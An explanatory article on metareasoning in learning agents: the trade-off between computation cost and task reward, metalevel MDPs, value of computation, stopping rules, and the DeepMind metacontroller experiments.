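# How Learning Agents Trade Computation Against Reward When Deciding to Stop Thinking

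## What does it mean for an agent to decide when to stop thinking?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in them, such as a chess program, a delivery drone or a language model that answers questions. Many agents can also do internal work before they act. A chess program tries out lines of play, for example, and a language model writes out intermediate reasoning. This work usually improves the choice, but past some point the improvement is too small to justify the extra time and electricity. Metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, is the problem of choosing which internal work to do and when to stop. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reasoning, which addresses the question "what should I do?", from metareasoning, which addresses "how should I decide what to do?"

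A programmer can write the stopping rule by hand, or an agent can learn it from experience, usually through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards.

### Agents, rewards and world models

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop. The agent keeps an internal state, which is its record of the situation. Its policy, a rule that maps states to actions, picks an action. The environment returns a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop starts again. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, meaning the sum averaged over chance outcomes. The reward from the outside world for doing the task well is called the task reward, to distinguish it from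 an internal penalty introduced later.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) defines an MDP by a set of states, including a starting state, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the expected reward for each transition. For a robot in a maze, the states are the squares and the actions are the moves. The transition probabilities might include a one-in-ten chance that the wheels slip, and the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

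In model-free learning, an agent learns its policy directly from interaction with its environment. The drawback, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that each improvement to the policy requires sampling from the environment, and a large task requires a great many samples. In model-based learning, the agent also uses its experience to fit a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. For example, a robot with a world model can work out where a left turn would take it without making the turn.

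An imagined turn like this is a computation, a unit of internal work that changes what the agent knows but leaves the world unchanged. Other examples are a simulated game of chess, a pass through a neural network, and a token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's reasoning. These units differ enormously in how much computing they require and how much the agent learns from them, but they can all be analyzed in the same way.

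The assumption that thinking leaves the world as it was is an idealisation. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues object that the conventional model of planning lets an agent pause and plan without consequences, whereas gravity keeps pulling on a drone while it hovers and plans. They also imagine a Mars rover that plans as a sandstorm approaches. More planning normally improves the rover's decision, but it drains the battery, and the storm may damage the rover if it plans for too long.

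### The objective

Nearly all the work on this problem shares one objective, with small variations. The agent should maximise

expected task reward − λ × expected number of computations

where λ (lambda) is the price of computation: the reward that the agent gives up for each unit. If the task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then λ = 0.06 means that a step of thinking pays for itself only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than six percentage points. Hay and colleagues prove that this is the value of any rule for choosing computations when each costs the same: the expected utility of the action finally taken, minus the unit cost times the number of computations. Their proof treats thinking as an MDP in its own right, the metalevel MDP, in which the actions are computations and "stop".

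The formula assumes that the cost of thinking can be subtracted from the benefit and that every unit of thinking costs the same. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines the expected value of computation more generally, as the net change in an agent's overall utility from some further computing. This reduces to gain minus cost only when utility can be split into separate benefit and cost terms that add together.

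Their medical example shows how the simple version can fail. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and an automated assistant must advise whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, every delay lowers the value of treating her, until treatment is worth no more than doing nothing. If she is only in mild distress, delay does no harm in their model, and further calculation may spare her a needless ventilator and the long hospital stay that can follow. The harm done by another minute of thinking therefore depends on her condition, which the assistant is still trying to determine. Hay and colleagues also call their fixed cost a simplification, but it is practical because a single number is easy to subtract from a reward.

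### Two problems, one price

Suppose an agent faces a hard problem. If it answers immediately, it is right with probability 0.50. Each step of thinking raises that probability by less than the step before, and reduces the agent's reward by λ = 0.06.

| Steps of thinking | Probability of solving | Gain from the last step | Cost so far | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
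| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.12 | **0.68** |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

The agent should stop after two steps. A third step would help it solve the problem more often, but the gain is 0.05 and the penalty for each step, λ, is 0.06. If λ were 0.03, the third step would be worth taking and the fourth would not. If λ were above 0.20, the agent should answer at once. Because the gains shrink steadily here, the agent can stop before the first step whose gain is smaller than λ. Where gains do not shrink, this rule can make the agent stop too early. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager who runs simulations of a tornado's path. One simulation may be too weak to rule out evacuating a city, while two or more together might be enough.

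Suppose the agent solves an easy problem with probability 0.95 if it answers immediately and 0.97 after one step of thinking. The step raises the probability of success by 0.02 but carries a penalty of 0.06, so the net value falls from 0.95 to 0.91 and the agent should not think at all.

No fixed number of steps suits both kinds of problem. Suppose that the two kinds are equally common, and that further steps leave the easy one at 0.97. An agent that never thinks then averages a net value of 0.725. Always taking one step gives 0.775, and always taking two gives 0.765. An agent that takes two steps on the hard problem and none on the easy one averages 0.815. It uses the same average computation as the agent that always takes one step, but solves 87.5% of the problems instead of 83.5%. This advantage comes entirely from how it divides its steps between the problems. The agent that always takes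 one step is a fixed-budget baseline, meaning the same system with the same amount of computation on every problem. A learned stopping rule has to beat this baseline to be worth using.

A budget sets a hard limit on computation, whereas a penalty reduces the reward for each step of thinking. With a budget of four steps per problem and no penalty, the agent has no reason to stop early if more thinking helps. It would use all four steps on the hard problem, where the last two add a combined 0.07, and it would think about the easy one as well, since 0.97 is better than 0.95. In Lin and colleagues' terms, planners that maximise reward within a time limit have no "conversion rate" between time and reward, whereas their own model counts both in the same "currency".

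When several problems share a budget of thinking steps, the budget can have the same effect as a penalty λ on each step. With two steps to divide between the hard problem and the easy one, the agent does best to use both on the hard one, as it would under any λ between 0.05 and 0.10. An agent can also face both a penalty and a budget. In one test task that Callaway and colleagues use, the agent predicts a two-way outcome, such as whether a stock price will go up or down. It gains 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong, loses λ for each piece of evidence it collects, and may collect at most 29 pieces.

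### Learning the choice from rewards

A real agent must judge whether another step of computation is worthwhile using only the problem and the results of its computations so far, without the two tables of probabilities that the agent in the example had.

Reinforcement learning can train that judgement by trial and error. At each step the policy outputs a probability of stopping, say 0.3. The agent stops and answers with that probability, and otherwise thinks for another step. When it answers, it receives the task reward minus λ for every step taken. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's parameters. If the total was high, the choices the agent made become more likely. If it was low, they become less likely or are reinforced less strongly. Over many thousands of problems, the choices that tend to precede high totals become the most likely.

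Methods of this kind are policy gradient methods. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, cover in the policy gradient chapter of their textbook. For each choice *a* that the agent made in state *s*, REINFORCE moves the policy's parameters in the direction

G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that choice, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest, and G is the total reward. Any one such move may be wrong, but the average over many runs points uphill on the objective. The die roll is essential. A yes-or-no decision has no slope to climb, because an agent cannot stop slightly more than it did last time. Its probability of stopping, however, can rise from 0.30 to 0.31.

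The weakness of the method is noise, which makes small differences between stopping points very slow to learn. On the hard problem, an agent that stops after two steps ends with 0.88 if its answer is right and −0.12 if it is wrong, so this sensible decision earns a negative total one time in five. Stopping after three steps yields 0.82 or −0.18. The two averages, 0.68 and 0.67, differ by a hundredth, while the result of a single run can vary by a whole point. Separating the averages by two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a difference real, would take about 11,500 runs of each. By the same standard, learning that two steps are better than none, 0.68 against 0.50, would take about 50 runs of each.

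A second difficulty is that the agent receives a single total reward for a whole series of choices. If it continued twice, then stopped and got the answer right, it can't tell from the total of 0.88 which of the three choices deserved the credit. The benefit of a step is also harder to see than its penalty, because the 0.06 penalty applies in every run, while the benefit appears only as a somewhat higher success rate across many runs.

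A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the total, typically an estimate of the agent's usual reward in that situation. (This is unrelated to the fixed-budget baseline above.) With a baseline of 0.68, a correct answer after two steps counts as +0.20 and a wrong one as −0.80, so the policy responds to whether a run went better or worse than usual. Packt's textbook extract *REINFORCE with baseline method* states that the baseline must not depend on the choice it helps to score. The average update then stays the same and its variance falls, which generally speeds up learning, although the noise from right and wrong answers remains.

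Noise is especially harmful if the agent settles too early. If a run of bad luck pushes the probability of stopping up to 0.99 at every point, the agent will think for two steps or more in only one run out of 10,000, and it will almost never see evidence that thinking increases its reward. To guard against this, designers often add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward during training for keeping choices uncertain. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a stopping probability q it is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is about 0.69 (in natural logarithms) when q is one half, about 0.06 when q is 0.99, and zero when the agent always does the same thing. The bonus keeps the agent trying both options long enough to compare them. But it isn't part of the objective the designer cares about, and if it is too large, the agent keeps choosing partly at random even after it has learned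 which option is better. Designers therefore often shrink the bonus as training proceeds.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of weighing the benefit of thinking against the resources it uses is much older than the methods for learning to do it. Hay and colleagues trace it to 1968, when James Matheson, a decision analyst, observed that decision theory could itself determine which computations to run, based on how much each was likely to improve the decision. That same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way. Good also gave the name "Type II rationality" to behaviour that takes into account the resources reasoning uses, an idea that Horvitz and colleagues date back to a 1952 paper. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, studied the subject for medical systems that had to give advice under time pressure. In *Reasoning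 about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), he divided the value of a computation into the value of its result and the disadvantages of obtaining it, including delay, and argued that under time pressure a rough method can be worth more than a complete analysis. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then applied the idea to game playing. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they treated each step of a search as a decision, like a move on the board, with a utility that a program could estimate. Their Othello program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a classical game-tree search method, while examining significantly fewer positions, although both programs judged positions with the same evaluation function.

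## How does classical theory treat thinking as a series of costly decisions?

The stopping problems in the previous section involved a single kind of thinking step, with success rates known in advance. Usually an agent also has to choose what to think about, and it can't know beforehand what a computation will reveal. Classical theory handles both difficulties with the metalevel MDP. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the idea as "an internal MDP schedules computations, which carry costs".

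### The metalevel MDP

Hay and colleagues describe the process for an agent that must choose one of several options, which they call arms, after the levers of slot machines. The agent does not know the options' values, but it can run computations, such as simulations, that provide evidence about them.

A state is the list of results so far, and the list is empty at the start. In each state the agent can run one of the available computations or stop. Running a computation adds its result to the list, and the transition probabilities are the agent's own predictions of that result, given the earlier ones. The rewards are

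computing: −λ

stopping in state s: maxᵢ μᵢ(s)

where μᵢ(s) is the expected utility of option i, given the results in s. In other words, an agent that stops takes the option that looks best and receives that option's expected utility.

The stopping reward is therefore the agent's estimate of the outcome, not the actual outcome. Callaway and colleagues point out that if the agent's model is unbiased, the estimate has the same average as the outcome but varies less. An agent that expects to succeed with probability 0.8 receives 0.8, instead of 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. This removes much of the noise that makes stopping rules slow to learn. But the agent's beliefs have to be sound, because an overconfident agent would be rewarded for its overconfidence.

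A metalevel policy is a rule that picks a computation or "stop" in every state. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, characterises the best such policy with a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that can follow it. Tuisov works with losses. In terms of rewards, the equation is

V(s) = max { maxᵢ μᵢ(s), max over c of [ −λ + E V(s′) ] }

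The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the value of running the best computation c, arriving in a new state s′ and continuing optimally from there. (E denotes the average over possible results.) The difference between continuing with c and stopping is the value of computation:

VOC(c, s) = −λ + E V(s′) − maxᵢ μᵢ(s)

The agent should stop exactly when no available computation has a positive value.

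This value is never negative if we don't count the computation used to get the result. An agent can always ignore a result and choose as it would have without it, so on average the result cannot make its decision worse. A single simulation can still mislead the agent, and the guarantee fails if the agent draws the wrong conclusions from its results.

A computation can also be highly informative but have no value. Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 1 or 2. A computation that reveals B's worth removes all the agent's uncertainty, but the agent will choose A whatever the result. Tuisov proves that always picking the most informative computation can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

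### How long an optimal agent thinks

In the simplest case that Hay and colleagues solve, an agent has one option with a known value, m = 0.5, and another that succeeds at an unknown rate. At first, the agent considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. It can simulate the unknown option any number of times, and each simulation succeeds with a probability equal to the true rate. Hay and colleagues call this the one-armed Bernoulli problem, after the Bernoulli variable, which is always either 0 or 1.

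After k successes in n simulations, the agent's estimate of the unknown rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Before any simulation, the estimate is 1/2, so the options tie and stopping gives an expected reward of 0.5. One success raises the estimate to 2/3, and the agent would switch to the unknown option. One failure lowers it to 1/3, and the agent would keep the known option, whose expected reward is still 0.5. The two results are equally likely, so the expected reward after one simulation is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12, a gain of 1/12, or about 0.083. At λ = 0.01, this gain is more than eight times the penalty for running the simulation.

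The value of perfect information limits how many computations an optimal agent should run. It is the amount the agent would gain, on average, if it could learn the truth about every option before choosing. Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most this value divided by λ. The objective in the previous section subtracts the cost of thinking from the quality of the decision. An optimal policy does at least as well on this objective as stopping at once, so the cost of its thinking cannot exceed the improvement in its decision. That improvement, in turn, cannot exceed the value of perfect information. In the example, an agent that knew the unknown rate would get 0.5 when the rate was below one half and 0.75 on average when it was above, or 0.625 overall. This is 0.125 more than the 0.5 it would get by stopping at once, so at λ = 0.01 an optimal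 agent runs at most 12.5 simulations on average.

A limit on the average does not rule out an occasional very long run. To limit every run, Hay and colleagues use the myopic rule, which assumes that at most one more computation will follow. This rule compares stopping now with computing once and then stopping. They prove two things about it:

- Where the myopic rule computes, the optimal policy does too. Computing once and then stopping is one of the plans open to the optimal policy. If that plan beats stopping now, stopping now cannot be optimal.
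- If the myopic rule stops in some state and in every state that the agent could reach from there, the optimal policy also stops. Take any plan for further thinking. Its last computation is not worth the price, so the agent does better to drop it. The same then applies to the computation before that, and so on until none is left.

In the one-armed problem, another simulation is most valuable when the options are tied. A success then has probability m and raises the estimate by (1 − m)/(n + 3), while a failure leaves the agent with the known option. The gain is m(1 − m)/(n + 3), which shrinks as evidence accumulates because each new result moves the estimate less. With m = 0.5 the gain is 0.25/(n + 3), and it falls to 0.01 at n = 22. From then on the myopic rule stops whatever the results have been. Since n can only grow, the optimal policy stops too. The general limit is

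m(1 − m)/λ − 3

computations, or 22 here. It also makes the problem easy to solve exactly, by working backwards from the last simulation that could be worth running.

Not every problem has such a limit. Suppose the agent knows that the success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. At λ = 0.005, the best policy is to continue until the difference reaches two in either direction. One success and one failure return the agent to where it began, which happens in two simulations with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 (the paper prints 1/3). The agent needs 3.6 simulations on average, but about three runs in 10,000 last beyond 20, and no fixed number of simulations is enough for every run. An optimal agent can therefore use more computation on a decision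 than the decision is worth, but only through bad luck, because each further simulation was worth running when the agent chose it.

### When looking one step ahead fails

The myopic rule can stop where an optimal policy would continue. Suppose an agent solves a problem with the following probabilities, and λ = 0.06.

| Steps of thinking | Probability of solving | Gain from the last step | Cost so far | Net value |
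|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.18 | **0.62** |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The first step gains 0.05 but incurs a computation penalty of 0.06, so the myopic rule stops immediately with a net value of 0.20. The best plan takes three steps and nets 0.62. The true value of the first step is 0.42, because it makes the second and third possible, but the myopic estimate of its value is −0.01.

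Curves like this are common. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, note that many algorithms have a setup phase during which the answer doesn't improve. Others stall, then improve again after switching to a different search method.

Steadily accumulating evidence can cause the same failure. In the problem with rates of 1/3 and 2/3, the myopic rule runs one simulation and stops. If that simulation succeeds, one failure would only restore the tie, so no single result can improve on the agent's current choice. Two failures could, but the rule considers only one more simulation. With a penalty of λ = 0.005 per simulation, it nets about 0.523, against 0.532 for the optimal policy. The loss is small here, but it grows when there are many options and the penalty is low. When Hay and colleagues tested several rules on problems with 25 options,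 the myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change the agent's choice.

The rule remains in use because it requires predicting only the gain from the next computation. *DeepJEPA* (2026) applies it inside a learned world model that can refine its prediction of each imagined step up to four times. A small component of the network estimates how much the next refinement would help, and the model continues only while that estimate exceeds a threshold. The component learns from how much each refinement reduced the prediction error during training.

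### Why bandit methods do not fit

Choosing which option to simulate looks like the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts. A standard bandit algorithm, UCB1, scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for machines it has tried less often, then plays the machine with the highest score. The UCT method applies UCB1 throughout a tree of simulated moves, and the successful Go program MoGo used it to choose which lines of play to simulate.

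Hay and colleagues argue that choosing which moves to simulate is not a bandit problem, although UCB1 treats it as one. A gambler loses money by trying a bad machine, but an agent incurs the same penalty λ for simulating a move whether the move is good or bad. UCB1 therefore examines options with low estimates too rarely, because it is designed to avoid losses that do not occur in simulation. It also has no stopping rule, because bandit algorithms are designed for an endless series of trials.

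To test the argument, they gave UCB1 and two rules based on the estimated value of information the same fixed budgets, from 200 samples upwards, on problems with 25 options. UCB1 did considerably worse at every budget. They then modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to use the value of information to choose the first move of each simulation, while keeping UCT for later moves. The modified program stopped when the estimated value of another simulation fell below 10⁻⁶, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. At 10,000 simulations per move on a 9×9 board, it won 64% of games against Pachi's UCT engine, which was not the program's strongest. Part of this advantage came from saving simulations for later turns, so the result does not isolate the effect of choosing what to simulate.

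Bandit problems have another convenient property that metareasoning lacks. When the machines are independent and future payouts count for steadily less, the gambler can compute a score for each machine from that machine's record alone. Always playing the highest score, known as the Gittins index, is optimal. An example from Hay and colleagues shows that no such score exists for computations. A risky option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and a steady one is worth 0.25 or 1.75. A third option has a known value. The agent can pay 0.2 to learn exactly what the risky option is worth, and another 0.2 to learn the same about the steady one. Solving the problem for two values of the known option gives these expected net values:

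| Known option is worth | Stop at once | Examine the risky option first | Examine the steady option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | **1.05** | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | **1.20** |

The best first computation depends on the value of the known option, even though neither computation reveals anything about that value. Bad news about the steady option is more useful when the known option is worth 1, because the agent can take the known option instead. When the known option is worth 0, the agent has little to fall back on. A score based on each option's own record would rank the two computations the same way in both cases.

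The value of the known option has a more orderly effect on when to stop. Hay and colleagues prove that, in any given state, the values of the known option for which thinking is worthwhile form a single unbroken range. If that range exists, it includes the value of the best other option. Thinking is therefore worthwhile only when the two values are reasonably close.

Economists study nearly the same problem, called Pandora's box. A searcher faces closed boxes containing prizes of unknown value, pays to open them, and keeps one prize. Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that if the searcher must open a box before taking it, a simple score for each box gives the best policy. These scores no longer suffice if the searcher may also take a box unopened, just as an agent may choose an option it has not examined. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that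 finding the best policy is then NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of boxes.

Good approximations still exist. Using Weitzman's scores or taking the most promising box unopened, whichever is better, guarantees at least half the best possible payoff. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022) shows that a somewhat larger set of simple policies always includes one that achieves at least 80%. It also gives a polynomial-time method that gets as close to the optimum as desired, though its running time rises steeply with the accuracy required. These guarantees assume that the boxes are independent and that one inspection fully reveals a box, whereas a simulation usually reveals much less.

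### Practical approximations

The blinkered policy of Hay and colleagues looks further ahead than the myopic rule. For each option, it assumes that all future computations will concern that option alone, and it compares the option with the best of the others at their current estimates. This splits a problem with 25 options into 25 one-armed problems, which are easy to solve. The policy's estimate of a computation's value always lies between the myopic estimate and the true value. In the 25-option test, it did significantly better than every other rule across a wide range of penalties per computation.

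The method depends on each computation informing the agent about only one option. Route planning violates that condition, because a single road can belong to many routes. Callaway and colleagues developed a more general method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, which learns from experience how far to look ahead. Although the true value of a computation is usually too hard to calculate, one can calculate limits on it. Leaving the price aside, a computation is worth at least its myopic gain and at most the value of perfect information. In the one-armed problem above, the first simulation must be worth between 0.083 and 0.125. The method estimates the value of each computation as a weighted mixture:

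VOC ≈ w₁ × myopic gain + w₂ × perfect information + w₃ × perfect information on relevant facts − w₄ × λ

The third quantity covers only the facts relevant to the same options as the computation, because in a large problem the value of full knowledge is a very loose upper limit. The first three weights sum to 1. The fourth is at least 1, to allow for the cost of later computations. Training tests different weights on simulated problems and keeps those that give the highest average reward after computation costs.

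The best weights depend on λ, the reward deducted for each computation. In a task with one uncertain quantity, the true value of computation was calculated and the mixture was fitted to it by regression, without the restrictions on the weights. At λ = 0.001, the fit put a weight of 0.76 on perfect information and 0.46 on the myopic gain. At λ = 0.1, it put all the weight on the myopic gain and matched the true values perfectly. Looking one step ahead is enough when λ is so high that a second computation would rarely be worthwhile.

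The method was tested on the two-way prediction task from the previous section, on choices among two to five options, and on planning a path through a branching tree of rewards. In the prediction task, the learned rule came within 5.2% of the optimum at every computation penalty, and it averaged 20% more reward than the myopic rule where the optimal policy made more than one observation. The table gives average reward minus the computation penalty, and the planning figures are per step of the path.

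| Rule | Choosing an option | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | – |
| Blinkered policy (adapted for planning) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | – |
| As much computation as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

Calculating the optimal planning policy was feasible only for the two smallest tree sizes, where the learned rule achieved 98.4% of the optimum. The deep Q-network, a general-purpose reinforcement learning system, had to learn the value of computation without the three calculated quantities. It did worse than the myopic rule, although it trained on more than five times as many problems as the learned rule. Most of the new method's advantage therefore seems to come from the theory built into it.

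That advantage does not carry over to every task. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) compared the learned weights with the myopic rule on larger planning problems, where revealing the rewards along possible routes lowers the agent's score. With five possible destinations, the myopic rule earned 205.4 points and the learned weights 204.4, a difference well within the noise. The destinations had the most variable rewards, so revealing a single one could often change the choice of route, which probably explains why one step of lookahead was enough.

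Consul and colleagues also found a flaw in the cost term. When valuing a computation, the original method included the benefits of many later ones but based the cost on a single computation. This biased it towards inspecting places where many routes meet, even when their rewards didn't matter. Its running time also grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and it could handle at most 36 locations within eight hours. Choosing a destination first and then a route to it, together with a faster way of calculating the value of perfect information, raised the limit to 540.

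A learned rule can also start from an existing algorithm. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay started with UCT and used reinforcement learning to improve how it chose simulations in the board game Hex. The improved version beat UCT with few simulations, when each choice matters most.

### The cost of metareasoning

Choosing computations is itself a computation. If it takes longer than the thinking it saves, the agent would do better without it.

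Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate how hard it can be to divide computing time with the example of a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. The company knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given time on each city's routes. With five hours of computing, it saves the most by dividing the time between the first two cities. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third, so it cannot simply extend its five-hour plan. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of allocation problem is NP-complete, even with perfect predictions. It becomes tractable if each hour spent on a city saves less than the hour before, which is also when the myopic rule works well.

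Uncertainty about results adds to the difficulty. Deciding which of several options to evaluate under a limited budget is NP-hard even when each evaluation is a single simple test. Choosing a sequence of tests to identify the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Both findings concern budgets, and Conitzer and Sandholm left open the case in which each computation is instead deducted from the agent's reward. Later work on Pandora's box shows that the problem remains hard with such deductions, at least where they can differ between inspections.

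A deeper objection is that the agent would also need to decide how long to spend on metareasoning. That decision takes time too, so the same problem arises again, which Lin and colleagues describe as an infinite regress. They prove that optimal metareasoning about planning is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself, but they consider the extra computation too large to ignore.

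The regress arises only if the agent tries to make the best possible choice at every level. An agent that chooses computations by a fixed rule that takes little computation does not deliberate about the rule. It gives up optimality, but it may still do better than an agent that doesn't metareason. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning, but that some metareasoning can beat both extremes. Conitzer and Sandholm likewise say that their results are "not intended as an argument against metareasoning". They call for approximate methods, and for exact ones that are usually fast.

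Learning can also reduce the time an agent spends choosing computations, because it moves most of the work to a time when delay does no harm. Callaway and colleagues' method needs many simulated problems to find its weights, but the agent can then reuse them on each new problem. Applying the learned rule still takes time, which they measured in a tornado example. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate, and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned rule took one to three milliseconds to choose a simulation. Even when they assumed it took 3.6 seconds, metareasoning used up the time for at most one simulation. For every simulation length they tried, the learned rule led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities.

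The weather simulations were an easy case for metareasoning because they were slow. In follow-up tests with unrealistically short simulations, the learned rule often did better than the even division, sometimes with only half as many simulations. Once a simulation took much less time than choosing one, metareasoning was no longer worthwhile. A rule that takes a millisecond to apply adds almost nothing to an hour-long simulation, but it could double the time needed for a one-millisecond computation.

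## How did agents first learn to weigh imagined trials against reward?

The methods in the previous section require a designer who can calculate, or at least bound, what a computation is worth, and in most tasks nobody can. In 2017, two related DeepMind studies showed that neural networks can learn from experience how long to think. Their agents thought in imagination steps, trying a proposed action at each step in a world model instead of in the world.

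In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) built the first of these agents, which they called a metacontroller. They credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with a 1990 reinforcement learning system that already tested actions in a learned model. Their agent also learned to decide how many tests to run, and in which model, with a penalty for each test.

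### How the metacontroller works

The task was to steer a spaceship past one to five planets. The ship had enough fuel to fire its thrusters once, and it had to meet its mothership exactly 11 time steps later. The planets' gravity bent its path, so it was hard to tell from the starting positions which thrust would get it there. The task loss measured how far from the mothership the ship ended up. A loss is a reward with its sign reversed.

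The agent has four parts:

- The controller proposes an action, in this case the direction and strength of the thrust.
- The experts are world models that predict where a proposed thrust would take the ship. An agent can have several experts, which may differ in accuracy and price.
- The memory is a network that summarises the thrusts tried so far and their predicted outcomes.
- The manager decides whether to act or to "ponder", which means testing the current proposal with an expert. In the terms of the previous section, it is the metalevel policy.

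The word "ponder" comes from adaptive computation time, a method by which a network learns how many processing steps to run. For each scene, the agent goes through the following loop:

1. The controller proposes a thrust, based on the scene and the memory.
2. The manager uses the same information to choose between acting and pondering with one of the experts.
3. If the manager chooses to act, the ship fires the proposed thrust and the episode ends.
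4. If the manager chooses an expert, that expert predicts the outcome, the memory records it, the agent pays the expert's price, and the loop returns to the first step.

The manager does not receive the current proposal, so it has to predict from earlier results whether the controller's next thrust is likely to be good enough. In the experiments, the agent could ponder at most ten times.

The agent's objective is to minimise

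total loss = task loss + λ(k₁) + λ(k₂) + … + λ(k_N)

where N is the number of imagination steps, kₙ is the expert used in step n, and λ(k) is the price of expert k. This is the objective from the first section with its signs reversed, except that each expert has its own price.

### What trains each part

Learning by trial and error is noisy, as the first section explained. Hamrick and colleagues used it to train only the manager, and trained the other parts with more direct signals.

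After each real flight, the training procedure compares an expert's prediction with what the ship did and adjusts the expert to reduce the error.

The controller's output is continuous, so it can be trained by gradient descent. A slightly stronger thrust, or one turned slightly to the left, changes the task loss by a small amount, and training moves the thrust in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the real world does not provide this gradient, training gets it from a critic, which is a differentiable model of how the thrust affects the task loss. Training then works backwards from the final thrust through the memory, the experts' predictions and the earlier proposals, so the controller can learn to make early proposals that are useful as tests, even if they would be poor actions. The memory is trained along with the controller, and neither is trained on the penalty for computation.

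The manager's choice between acting and pondering cannot be differentiated, so the manager learns by REINFORCE, the policy gradient method from the first section. Its training signal is the total loss, which includes a penalty for every imagination step.

This split trains the controller to make the best use of however many steps it gets, and the manager to judge whether more steps are worth the penalty λ for taking them. Controller training treats the manager's choices in that run as fixed, which leaves the controller's gradient unbiased. The penalty still affects the controller indirectly, because when λ is high, the manager usually acts early and the controller gets little practice at improving its first proposals.

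### What imagination was worth

To measure the benefit of imagination, Hamrick and colleagues first trained agents without a manager. Each agent ran a fixed number of imagined trials, from zero to ten, on every scene. The table gives the lowest average task loss on scenes with five planets.

| Model used for imagining | What it predicts | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.583 |
| Simple network | Final position | 0.375 |
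| Interaction network | Whole path | 0.117 |
| True simulator | Whole path, exactly | 0.0683 |

The interaction network, a neural network designed to model objects that act on one another, learned the ship's motion well enough to remove four-fifths of the loss. The simple network also helped, even though it was inaccurate. Part of the gain from the first imagination step may come from the extra parameters in the expert and the memory, which the agent without imagination lacks. Extra parameters cannot explain why a second step usually helped further, because the second step adds none.

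The useful number of steps depended on how many planets the scene had, so no fixed number suited every scene. Steps after the second or third helped little with one or two planets, but with four or five the loss kept falling for at least five to eight steps.

Hamrick and colleagues trained metacontrollers with 21 different penalties per step, from zero to 0.4. They compared each one with the fixed-step agent that had the lowest total loss at the same penalty, a demanding baseline because its number of steps is chosen in hindsight. The metacontrollers' total loss was still lower, by a median of 11% with the interaction network and 15% with the true simulator. The metacontrollers also pondered more on scenes where the agent without imagination did badly, at every penalty plotted.

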